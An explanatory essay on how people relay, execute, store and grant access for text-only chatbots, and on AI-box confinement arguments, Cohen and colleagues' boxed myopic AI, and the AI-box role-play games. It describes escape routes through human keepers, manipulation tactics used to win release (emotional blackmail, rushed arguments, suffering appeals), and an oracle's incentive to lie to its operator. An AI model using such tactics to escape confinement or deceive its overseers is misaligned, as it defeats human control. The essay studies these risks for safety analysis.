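# People as unwitting channels, tools and memory for AI systems

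## What a chatbot without tools lacks and what people can supply

A large language model is a computer program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Some can also search the web, run code or send email, but a text-only model can only exchange text with one person in one conversation. It may still have effects outside the conversation, because that person can run the code it produces, forward its messages, keep its notes or give it access to an account. People do these things daily, usually because they want the result, and often without realizing that they are supplying something the software lacks. How much they do this, and how knowingly, is relevant to an old idea in AI safety that a possibly dangerous system is harmless as long as it can only talk.

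### Session and context

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, writes a language model as $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the text that goes in, $y$ is a possible continuation, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers set by training. For a given $x$, the model yields a probability for each $y$, and the surrounding software picks a continuation using those probabilities. This process doesn't change $\theta$, so the model is the same after the reply as it was before the question.

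Within a conversation, a model's only record of what came before is the text it is given, so a chat feels continuous because other software resends the earlier messages. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, programmers who build on Claude must by default send the full history with every new request. An option still being tested stores the history on Anthropic's servers, but only until five minutes after the last request. Programmers can also write earlier "replies" in the history that Claude never gave.

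One such conversation is a session, and the text available to the model during it is the context. The context window is the limit on the context's size. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives this limit as up to a million tokens for the company's larger models, where a token is roughly four characters. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a longer context enlarges working memory but does not provide storage between sessions. Unless someone or something keeps a copy of the text and brings it back, the next session starts without that text.

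For now, a note that somebody pastes into the prompt is a better memory than most attempts to train facts into a model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article in Transformer, explains that developers freeze the weights when they release a model, partly because new training tends to overwrite what the model already holds. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by training a small open model on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asking about the first nineteen. The model got 1% of the questions right when training had repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46% when it had used two dozen varied examples per fact. The original model scored 91% when the fact was placed in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

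### What withholding tools would achieve

A text-only model also has no means of acting. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues use "affordance" for the resources and opportunities through which an AI system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a place to run code. They distinguish an affordance from a permission, which is authorisation to use one. For example, a system may have permission to publish posts but be unable to do so because it has no way to reach the website.

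Few assistants in 2026 are this limited. Anthropic's developer documentation lists tools for searching the web, running code, storing memories and operating a desktop computer. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts and that Claude shares it with Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The models themselves still keep nothing between chats, so these products store text outside the model, and software copies the relevant parts into the context.

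A model is now text-only mostly because someone has decided to withhold tools or memory from it. OpenAI, for example, leaves its newer form of memory off by default in its healthcare product and in workspaces for regulated organisations. Stix and colleagues argue that a system without access to email cannot exercise whatever ability it has to use email, and that limiting affordances therefore limits risk. This is plainly true of the system alone, but it is less clear when a user will copy the system's message into a mail program and send it.

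Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances, and they expect organisations to grant them anyway because restricted systems are less useful. Neither concern quite covers the user who leaves every restriction in place and does the missing work by hand. Even then, withholding affordances ensures that the system does nothing while nobody is there, and that each step passes through a person who could read it and refuse. The value of this depends on how often people do read and refuse, and on how much slower and more error-prone a person is than a tool. Usage records give some evidence of how often people read and refuse.

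### Four jobs, three routes

A person can do four kinds of work for a text-only model. They can execute an action the model's text describes, such as running a command or turning a valve. They can relay the text to another person, session or model. They can store text and bring it back later. They can also grant access by handing over a password or a file, or by approving something the system could not otherwise do.

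A person who executes, relays or stores something for a chatbot makes up for an affordance it lacks, and has to do so again each time. Granting access supplies the affordance itself. For example, once a person connects an email account to an assistant with the right tool, the assistant may no longer need the person.

People can relay text between two AI systems, so that the second can store it, in ordinary consumer use. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, a customer help page, gives users a prompt to paste into another company's chatbot. The prompt is a request for every memory that chatbot has stored about the user, in a single block that is easy to copy. The user then pastes the block into Claude, and the software turns it into memory entries. The import feature is also a bid for new customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature*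 (2026) describes it.

People come to do these jobs in different ways, including through rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any form of influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and deception is a special case of it. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as working "deliberately", which is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can yet say with confidence what a model intends. The distinction still holds without that word, because a false deadline bypasses the reader's judgment whether or not the model intended it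 to.

In the remaining route, reliance, a person does what the system needs as part of ordinary use, without any attempt to influence them. The table shows how one everyday example of each job would happen by each route.

| Job and example | Reliance | Persuasion by reasons | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute: paste a formula into a spreadsheet | The user asked for a formula | The reply shows correctly that the old formula miscounts | The reply falsely warns that the old formula will corrupt the file |
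| Relay: send a drafted email to a landlord | The user asked for a draft | The reply explains why a written notice protects a tenant | The reply invents a deadline of midnight |
| Store: keep a summary of the chat | The user wants to carry on tomorrow | The reply points out that the next session will start empty | The reply plays on guilt about "abandoning" the chatbot |
| Grant access: connect an email account | The user wants a tidier inbox | The reply sets out the benefits and the risks | The reply hides how much mail the assistant will read |

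There is no sharp boundary between reliance and persuasion. Even a reply that gives the user a command to run is influence in the broadest sense, because it affects what they type next. A workable test is whether the user already wanted to take that kind of step before the chatbot argued for it. By this test, a user who asks how to free up disk space and runs the suggested command is relying on the chatbot, while one who hadn't thought of connecting an email account until the chatbot brought it up is being persuaded.

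Counting manipulative cues can also miss reliance. Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity, which is how often a model uses such cues, separately from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. Reliance requires no attempt at manipulation, so a model could score zero for propensity and still have a great many people running its code.

### Ways of not knowing

An unwitting helper is unaware of the role they play because they don't know some fact about it. There are at least four such facts.

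People may not know the content of what they pass on. A user who pastes in a long command without being able to read it knows little more than that they are running something. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) retells an old criminal case with the same structure. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. Lawyers would call her an innocent agent, a person through whom someone else commits a crime.

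A person can also know the content without knowing the purpose. Krook imagines an AI agent that splits a terrorist plot into errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sports event, and hires a different person for each. Every errand is legal and none reveals the plan. People may also not know where information will end up, even in ordinary use. A user who mentions a client's name in a chat may not realise that the detail can turn up later when Cowork performs a task, or that in ChatGPT a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from.

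Finally, a person may not know that an AI is involved. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job listings on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software. The site listed the poster as "human" in all 99, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was involved. Some of those posters may well have been human, since people can use such channels too. Workers also saw only the task description, not the purpose of the task. These agents have tools, but a worker hired by an ordinary user on a chatbot's behalf would be no better informed.

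People can be ignorant to different degrees, and partly by choice. The FBI's *Money Mules*, a guide to people who move criminal money for others, distinguishes unwitting mules, who do not know of the scheme, from "witting" mules, who ignore warning signs or choose not to look, and from complicit mules. Krook notes that the law may likewise treat a "don't ask questions" attitude as guilty knowledge.

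A user who imports memories into Claude can read the list, knows what it is for and where it is going, and knows that there is an AI system at each end. If asked, they would probably say that they were moving their settings. It would not occur to them that they were helping an AI system remember, so it is unclear whether they count as unwitting.

These users are not unwitting by the definition above, because they are not missing any fact. Nor do they fit the FBI's middle category, since there were no warning signs to ignore. Stretching "unwitting" to cover anyone who does not think of their own conduct in these terms would include nearly every chatbot user, and would treat a worker deceived about an employer the same as a customer following a help page. It seems better to keep the word narrow and admit that many people who do these jobs are fully informed but not thinking about it. The distinction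 matters in practice because a warning or label can supply a missing fact, but these users already have the facts.

### A website repair

Suppose the volunteer who maintains a cycling club's website finds that it shows only an error page. The volunteer describes the fault to a text-only chatbot that has no memory and no connection to the server. The chatbot replies with a command that prints the end of the server's error log. The volunteer supplies the execution by pasting the command into a terminal, the window for typing instructions to a computer. The volunteer then copies the output back into the chat, where it joins the context much as a tool's result would. The chatbot replies that the disk is full and gives a second command, to delete old files.

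The volunteer is worried about deleting things, so they paste the diagnosis into another company's chatbot and ask whether it is right. The reply supports the diagnosis, except that one folder should stay, and the volunteer takes this correction back to the first chatbot. This is relaying, and it in effect lets two unconnected models exchange messages. The volunteer then asks for a summary of the work so far and saves it to a file, which is storage. The next evening they paste the summary into a new session, and the work resumes where it stopped. The last repair needs the database password, and the volunteer grants access by typing it into the chat so that the chatbot can return the complete command.

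All four jobs were done through reliance, and nobody intended anything beyond a working website. The volunteer was hardly unwitting, since they knew the purpose and knew they were dealing with chatbots. But they could not have explained every part of the delete command, and they may not have noticed that the log lines they pasted contained visitors' addresses, which the company behind the first chatbot now holds.

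In a text-only session, the password gives the chatbot permission but no way to log in, so the password has an effect only when the volunteer runs a command that contains it. But it is now part of the conversation, and a new summary may well include it. If the volunteer pastes that summary next month into an assistant that can run commands on the server, that assistant will be able to use the password itself.

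## Arguments about whether a system that can only talk is contained

In the website repair, a pasted summary may let an AI system log in to the server, though the volunteer never decided to allow that. Long before chatbots were in daily use, philosophers and computer scientists who were thinking of machines far more intelligent than humans argued that isolating an AI system fails in roughly this way, through the people who use it. They called isolating such a machine "boxing", and a boxed machine that only answers questions an "oracle".

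In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. He considers letting this happen inside a "leakproof" virtual world, which people could watch before deciding whether to give its inhabitants access to ours. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Yampolskiy tries to formalise the problem and proposes a protocol for more secure confinement. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracles, which are systems that only answer questions, in 2012, and Bostrom returned to confinement in *Superintelligence* (2014).

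Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is useful only if some of its output reaches people.
2. People act on some of that output.
3. Some of those acts have effects that the builders meant to withhold from the system.
4. A sufficiently capable system could shape which acts people take.
5. Therefore, a sufficiently capable system could bring about effects that its builders meant to withhold, even if it can only talk.

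The first three premises support the weaker conclusion that a boxed system has such effects through people whether or not anything steers them. The fourth premise adds that the effects can be steered. The full conclusion is about what could happen and has little bearing on how likely it is.

### Whether output has to reach people

Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that affects nobody is useless, and information leaves the box as soon as people observe the system.

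One objection is that the recipient need not be a person. If the task is to prove a theorem in a formal language, a small program can check the proof and show its owner only "valid" or "invalid". This greatly narrows the channel. A message of $k$ bits can take at most $2^k$ forms, so a one-bit verdict has two, a 20-bit message has about a million, and an ordinary paragraph has more than anyone could list. But somebody still learns the verdict and will presumably act on it. Programs also can't check most of what people want from an AI system, such as a diagnosis or a business plan. Builders can therefore make the output very small, but only by giving up most of the system's usefulness.

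### Whether people have to act on it

No one has to act on what a machine writes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) rely on this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* when they discuss the worry that their boxed system might threaten its operator with a disaster outside the room unless the operator rewards it. The machine could cause the disaster only through the operator, who can therefore defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

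That works for threats because the operator knows what the threatened outcome is and doesn't want it. It works much less well for advice, because someone who asks for a treatment plan wants to carry it out, and a rule against ever carrying out an answer would again make the box pointless. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) lists three ways people remain vulnerable to an oracle: traps, social engineering (tricking people into breaking security rules), and dependence, which is habitual reliance and requires no trick.

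### Whether people can supply what the builders withheld

The most literal form of boxing is physical containment. According to an account of Bostrom's book published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, this means letting the system act only through a specific set of devices and removing others, such as robotic arms. A processor could generate radio waves by moving electrons around, so the box may also need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them. These measures don't stop a person from reading the screen, walking out and sending an email.

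Such people may not be able to supply much. An oracle's user is usually not responsible for containing it, has no access to the laboratory, and can do only what they could already do without it. This objection seems right for rare abilities, since few users could start a factory at a chatbot's suggestion. It is much weaker for sending messages, running code and storing files, which a text-only model cannot do but nearly every user can.

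The system's keepers might also release it for their own reasons, without any pressure from the system. Chalmers pointed out that they would presumably have some way to let it out, such as connecting it to the internet, and that many of the system's benefits may come from doing so.

### Whether a capable system could steer people

The claim about steering is the boldest of the four premises. Chalmers expected that a system could win people over by describing what it would do for them outside, such as curing diseases or ending poverty. He argued that a system far beyond human intelligence could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released, so that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". In 1993, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge had compared such a system to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the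 person would surely come up with helpful advice that also set them free.

Chalmers proposed keeping information about people out of the box, because a system with access to human texts could model much of our psychology. Language models learn from human text, so they don't meet this condition.

Still, nobody has shown that high intelligence brings this power. Elsewhere in the same article, Chalmers calls it an open question how far different cognitive capacities increase together, and allows that programming ability might grow enormously without a matching growth in the ability to solve social problems. If that is possible, it is too early to be nearly certain that the system would escape. There may also be people whom no text would persuade to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to test this with role-play games in which a person played the AI.

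But the argument doesn't require a system that people can't resist. When several answers would satisfy a user equally well, the system's choice of answer determines what the user does next. Someone who asks which of three adequate programs to install will probably install the one the reply recommends, without needing to be persuaded. Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch a bias peculiar to one oracle, but not one they all acquired from similar training.

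These authors denied that a box gives a guarantee, but they still saw some value in boxing. Chalmers thought it promising for early systems, Yampolskiy hoped that better confinement might delay harm while people enjoyed the benefits, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks oracles as "strictly safer than general AIs".

### Many people instead of one

The older texts mostly imagine a single keeper, or a small group, whom the system must win over. A chatbot may have millions of users, so even a very weak influence may succeed with somebody. Suppose that a model makes the same request of $N$ people and that each complies with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that nobody complies is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one person does is

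$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p = 0.0001$ and $N = 50{,}000$ this comes to about 99%, and the expected number of people who comply is $Np = 5$. All the figures in this calculation are invented. Real compliance rates have to come from experiments in which chatbots ask people to do things.

The 99% figure matters only if one person's compliance is enough and any of the people asked will do. If the effect required ten people to comply, the chance would be about 3%. If it required one particular person, such as the holder of the only key, the chance would remain $p$ no matter how many others the model asked.

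People can also report the attempt. Suppose that the model approaches them one at a time, that each complies with probability $p$, reports with probability $q = 0.001$ and otherwise does nothing, and that the first report puts an end to the attempt. If $k$ people do nothing before the first one complies, the probability of that sequence is $(1-p-q)^k\,p$. Adding up over all values of $k$ gives the chance that a success comes before the first report:

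$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p-q)^k\,p=\frac{p}{p+q}=\frac{0.0001}{0.0011}\approx 0.09.$$

The sum covers infinitely many people, but somebody among the first 50,000 is practically certain to comply or report, so stopping there gives practically the same answer. The chance of success has dropped from 99% to 9%. It now depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$, so a subtler request that halves both doesn't change it.

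This assumes that somebody reads the report and stops the model at once. If the model approaches $L$ more people in the meantime, the chance of success becomes

$$1-\frac{q}{p+q}(1-p)^L,$$

which is about 18% for $L = 1{,}000$ and 67% for $L = 10{,}000$. A popular chatbot talks with a great many people at the same time. If it reaches all 50,000 before anyone reacts, the chance is back at 99%.

Independence between people is the more doubtful assumption, since they are all dealing with the same model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each person complies with probability 0.0002, and a 50% chance that the request never works on anyone, perhaps because a filter blocks it everywhere. The average is still 0.0001, but the chance of at least one success among 50,000 people falls to about 50%. Uncertainty about a shared factor can never raise the chance of at least one success above what it would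 be for independent people with the same average, but it does make a large number of simultaneous successes more likely.

Differences between individuals have the opposite effect. If five of the 50,000 were sure to comply and the rest were immune, the average probability of compliance would again be 0.0001, but success would be certain. People also influence each other, as when a news story makes thousands of them more cautious.

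Reporting is also a defence against attempts, but the system makes no attempt when a user relies on it. A user who asked for a script and ran it has nothing to report, so $q$ is close to zero, while $p$ may be quite large.

### Boxed myopic AI

Another approach is to give a system nothing to gain from manipulating people. In one design for an oracle, software hides a small random share of the answers from people and sends them to an automated checker, and only these hidden answers earn a reward. This gives the oracle a reason to be accurate but none to manipulate its readers. The design works only for questions whose answers software can check.

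Cohen and colleagues wanted something more general. Their theoretical design, boxed myopic artificial intelligence, is a reinforcement learner, a system that chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. A very capable reinforcement learner would ordinarily have a reason to seize power over the outside world, because it could then set its reward as high as possible and keep it there.

In the design, the computer stands in a sealed room with one door. An operator in the room reads the text that the machine prints on a screen, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Work proceeds in episodes of $m$ steps. At step $j$ of episode $i$, the machine aims to maximise the expected total of the rewards still to come in that episode,

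$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right],$$

where $r_{(i,j')}$ is the reward at step $j'$. It is myopic in that later episodes count for nothing. If the operator presses the button to leave, the software gives a reward of zero for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.

The operator is thus the machine's only causal path to the outside, and nothing the operator does there can change the reward for an episode that has ended. This removes the machine's incentive to recruit the operator to help it seize power. The protection comes from the physical barrier and the timing of the episode's end. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the operator is there to judge answers that no program can score, and that having a human in the loop is not a safety measure.

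But the machine acts on a model of the world that it has to learn, and that model could be wrong in a dangerous way. It might represent the reward as whatever number the computer's memory holds. The machine would then have a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits past experience just as well as the correct one.

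To rule it out, Cohen and colleagues give each model an initial weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory the model can use to work out what happens within an episode and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ penalizes memory more heavily. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must keep track of those events during the episode, while a model in which they don't can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it represents does not depend on outside events caused by the machine's actions in that episode. They prove that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the machine eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

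The proof assumes that the room lets no information out, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that a true model of the world is among those the machine considers from the start. It also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Evidence for this last assumption is thin. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked at neural networks that did well on ten simulated control tasks. For the three tasks with two to four state variables, the widest layer had 8 to 24 units, and for the two tasks with 24 variables it had 400 and 1,600. This compares different tasks, but the assumption is about adding the outside world to the same task, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter do not regard the matter as settled. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, for an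 algorithm that would have to simulate the entire world and that no real computer could run.

The sealed door also gives the machine an incentive to lie to the operator. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post presenting the design, a reader imagined the operator asking whether certain symptoms call for emergency treatment. Even if they do, the machine would earn more reward by answering no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards.

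Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only what the machine has a reason to bring about. Cohen and colleagues note that it can affect the outside world only by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly. An operator who leaves with an answer and uses it becomes such an agent. The machine is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, and these need not be correct. For example, an operator might ask for a cheap weedkiller and take home a convincing recipe that later poisons a river. Because the reward does not depend on the river, the machine has no reason either to poison it or to protect it.

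Cohen and colleagues consider wrong answers tolerable, because people can discover the fault and next time ask the machine for the best case against a new proposal. This is reasonable when the alternative is a machine that seeks power, but the first fault still harms someone. The 2021 version adds two variants that aim at correct answers. In one, two machines argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator states a probability $c$ that some event will happen, and the machine scores $\log c$ if it does and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't, so it gains by improving the operator's forecasts. Either variant might expose a faulty recipe, but even a correct recipe can poison a river if enough people use it.

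An ordinary chat does not take place in a sealed room. When the cycling club's volunteer ran commands on the server, the results came back within the same session. If the volunteer then rated the chat, the rating would depend partly on what had happened to the server. A system that learned to maximise such ratings within a session would therefore have an incentive to affect the world outside the chat, and the sealed room is meant to remove that incentive.

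## The AI-box role-play experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began betting against people who were certain that no text could make them release a dangerous machine. He would play the confined AI, and the other person would play the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the gatekeeper kept the AI confined. That July, in *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that he had won the first two games.

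The next day Yudkowsky explained that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI might say to persuade them, and he wanted the game to show that they were wrong. The game can show that a gatekeeper's confidence was misplaced, but it can't show that the confidence was justified, because a more capable machine might have succeeded where the human failed.

### The rules

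Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after the second game, though he says he had kept to them in both. The person playing the AI may lie, plead and threaten within the story, but may not bring in anything real, such as a promise to pay the gatekeeper afterwards. The only real money is the sum the players agree on beforehand. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full time and may not turn away from the screen and listen to music. Otherwise the gatekeeper can resist by any means, including using bad logic, breaking character and refusing to be convinced.

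Several rules favour the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type "here's a cure", and within the story the cure is real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when testing the machine or reading its code. The gatekeeper is a single person with both the power and the right to let the AI out, and may not consult real friends or defer to a committee. But the gatekeeper settles any dispute about the rules and is the one who has to announce publicly that the AI is out.

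To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in reply to another question doesn't count. The AI player also can't win by persuading the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, or to grant "input-only" internet access that actually lets the AI send requests to websites. Yudkowsky excludes these last two even though he says a real AI could obviously use them to escape. He also excludes talking to a night janitor who has a mobile phone, which a real AI might do if security were lax.

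Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because readers of a transcript would say that they wouldn't have fallen for that argument. He has a point, since a different gatekeeper would have faced different arguments. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a gatekeeper gave in because of a powerful argument, because of a bribe, or to make a point about AI safety.

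### The known games

By 2008 Yudkowsky had played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Others took up the game, mostly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* (2013) describes a stricter version in which the gatekeeper must give proper replies and may not browse the web during play. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a software engineer known as Datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra. The table lists these games and others that at least one player has described. A dash means the players gave no figure.

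| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Length | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | at least 2 h | AI |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | at least 2 h | AI |
| Yudkowsky, third game | unnamed | thousands of dollars on offer | — | AI |
| Yudkowsky, fourth and fifth games | unnamed | thousands of dollars on offer | — | Gatekeeper, both times |
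| Tuxedage, January 2013 | Leotal | — | 6 h | Gatekeeper |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | Tuxedage | — | 1 h 20 min | Gatekeeper (AI player conceded) |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more for a win | — | AI |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for a win | 2 h 30 min | Gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage, September 2013 | anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for a win | 5 h | Gatekeeper |
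| Tuxedage, by December 2013 | anonymous | — | — | AI |
| Davin, 2015 | Tarwedge | — | 2 h 32 min | AI |
| Ra, 2024 | Datawitch | none | about 4 h | AI |
| A LessWrong user | DaemonicSigil | none | — | Gatekeeper (AI player gave up) |
| Another LessWrong user | anonymous | — | 2 h 20 min | Gatekeeper |

The AI side won seven of these fifteen games. Tuxedage reports three wins and three losses of his own. That record seems to include the game he won as gatekeeper, though one of his notes could mean that he won a third time as the AI. The list also leaves out the largest series. According to *AI Boxing*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all of them.

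Hardly any transcripts of wins are public. Yudkowsky has never released his, and Tuxedage said he would release his only for an absurd amount of money. Davin and Tarwedge published theirs, with one missing section reconstructed from memory. A player called Khoth also published a log, which LessWrong users were discussing in 2014. The AI side apparently won that game with a tactic that followed the letter of the rules but ignored their spirit.

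### How gatekeepers gave in

Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic is the best described of the secret games. SoundLogic had played gatekeeper before and never lost. Tuxedage researched his opponent's personality and ethical views and wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail, though he expected to have time for seven or eight at most. He then presented arguments and contradictions quickly so that SoundLogic couldn't consider them carefully. This is manipulation as Akbulut and colleagues use the term.

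When readers asked whether he stood by his decision to let the AI out, SoundLogic replied that, after a fair bit of thought, he did not. He compared what had happened to a "let the AI out of the box phase". If release were irreversible, a temporary change of mind would be enough for a real AI to escape. But his answer also suggests that a compulsory overnight delay or a second person's approval might have stopped him, and the rules allow neither.

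In the published win, the AI was played by Davin, an experienced text role-player who expected to lose and who played from inside a closet furnished with pillows and a lamp. Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, put the AI's chances at zero and spent much of the session asking questions to use up the time. Davin argued that it was cruel to keep a thinking being locked up, and then that the project might be restoring the AI from a backup each time the confinement broke it, so that it suffered repeatedly without remembering. Tarwedge let the AI out after two hours and 32 minutes. Under the terms Davin had stated at the start, the AI had lost at two hours and 30 minutes, but Tarwedge hadn't looked at the clock.

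A LessWrong member who reviewed the log accepted the result as a win, but worried that the agreed back-story, in which competent people had built the machine, might have encouraged Tarwedge to trust it. Davin thought the argument would work on many people but not on strict consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results.

Other emotional attacks failed. One AI player told the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, that a program would send the most disgusting text on the internet, line by line, until DaemonicSigil typed the words that would release the AI. The program did not exist. DaemonicSigil replied "Acknowledged", and the AI player, who had prepared little else, eventually gave up.

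Players on both sides were poor at predicting results. Alexei, the gatekeeper, gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning. Alexei won, but reported that he had come close to losing a couple of times. Tuxedage had put his own chances at 90% in that game and 85% in the next, and lost both. Alexei concluded that failing to think of an argument that would persuade him was a terrible way to estimate how persuadable he was, which is also Yudkowsky's point.

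### What the wins and losses are worth

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the share of wins in the table means very little because the players chose each other and chose what to report. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, Tuxedage took the highest bidders, and Datawitch lived with the person playing the AI. One reader of Datawitch's account wondered whether gatekeepers keep quiet when they win "predictably", as that reader had done.

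Such silence can distort the record a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI side wins 5% of games, and that players report every such win but only a tenth of the gatekeepers' wins. The AI side's share of the reported games would then be

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.1}\approx 0.34.$$

A true rate of one in twenty would thus look like one in three.

Collusion is harder to rule out but seems an unlikely explanation for the whole record. Leotal, who had beaten Tuxedage in January, read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that it followed the rules. Alexei did the same for the anonymous game that came after his own. Yudkowsky's third gatekeeper argued that if the early wins had been staged, Yudkowsky would hardly have gone on to play for large sums and lose. Still, Leotal and Alexei were friendly readers from the same small forum, so their checks offer little protection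 against collusion if they and the players all wanted to show that boxing fails.

The money may matter more. The players gave stakes for ten of the games. The AI side won four of the five that were played for $60 or less, and one of the five played for hundreds or thousands of dollars. If the five wins had fallen among the ten games at random, the chance of a split at least this uneven in that direction would be

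$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{1}+\binom{5}{5}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{5}}=\frac{26}{252}\approx 0.10.$$

This is suggestive at best, because people who put up large sums may differ in other ways from people who play for $10. But the one exception fits the pattern, since the gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game later explained that he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he was interested in Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that Yudkowsky could not have won against anyone with a real motive to hold out, and that the two defeats that followed showed Yudkowsky had no persuasive superpower.

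That seems right about Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that gatekeepers with money at stake are safe. Leaving out the third gatekeeper's game, the AI side lost all four high-stakes games. Even with a 20% chance of winning each game, it would lose four in a row $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time, and a safeguard that failed one time in five would be worthless. Another LessWrong user argued that even a 1% win rate would be a serious weakness, because other safeguards don't help if the AI can persuade its keeper to switch them off. The third gatekeeper, who still favoured boxing after letting the AI out, answered that builders can make escape attempts less likely, for example by designing a system that would not gamble on a small chance of success.

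Nobody knows whether a real gatekeeper would be easier or harder to persuade than a player. *AI Box Role Plays*, a LessWrong discussion, includes arguments for both views. A real gatekeeper has far more reason to resist, because the world may be at risk. But a real gatekeeper also has reasons to say yes that a player can ignore, such as the offer of a cure for cancer, which would save people in reality but not in a game. Datawitch adds that a player has to hold out for only an evening, whereas a real gatekeeper would face the AI full-time.

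Finally, a person played the AI. Yudkowsky thought this made the game harder for his side, since a superhuman machine would be more persuasive. Today's models may already have some of that advantage. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that leading models were more persuasive than people paid to persuade, although people complied less over repeated interactions once the AI had proved unreliable. Persuading someone in an experiment is still very different from persuading a forewarned person to do the one thing they have resolved not to do.

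There seems to be no published series of experiments in which a language model plays the AI against human gatekeepers, though it would now be easy to run one and publish every log. In October 2025 somebody tried the reverse, asking Claude to play a safety researcher who interviews a confined superintelligence named Alex. Claude declined the role in its first reply, saying that playing an unsuspecting character would make it easier to manipulate, so the game never began. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) studies persuasion among language models in a social hierarchy, without a human gatekeeper.

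### Help that doesn't count as release

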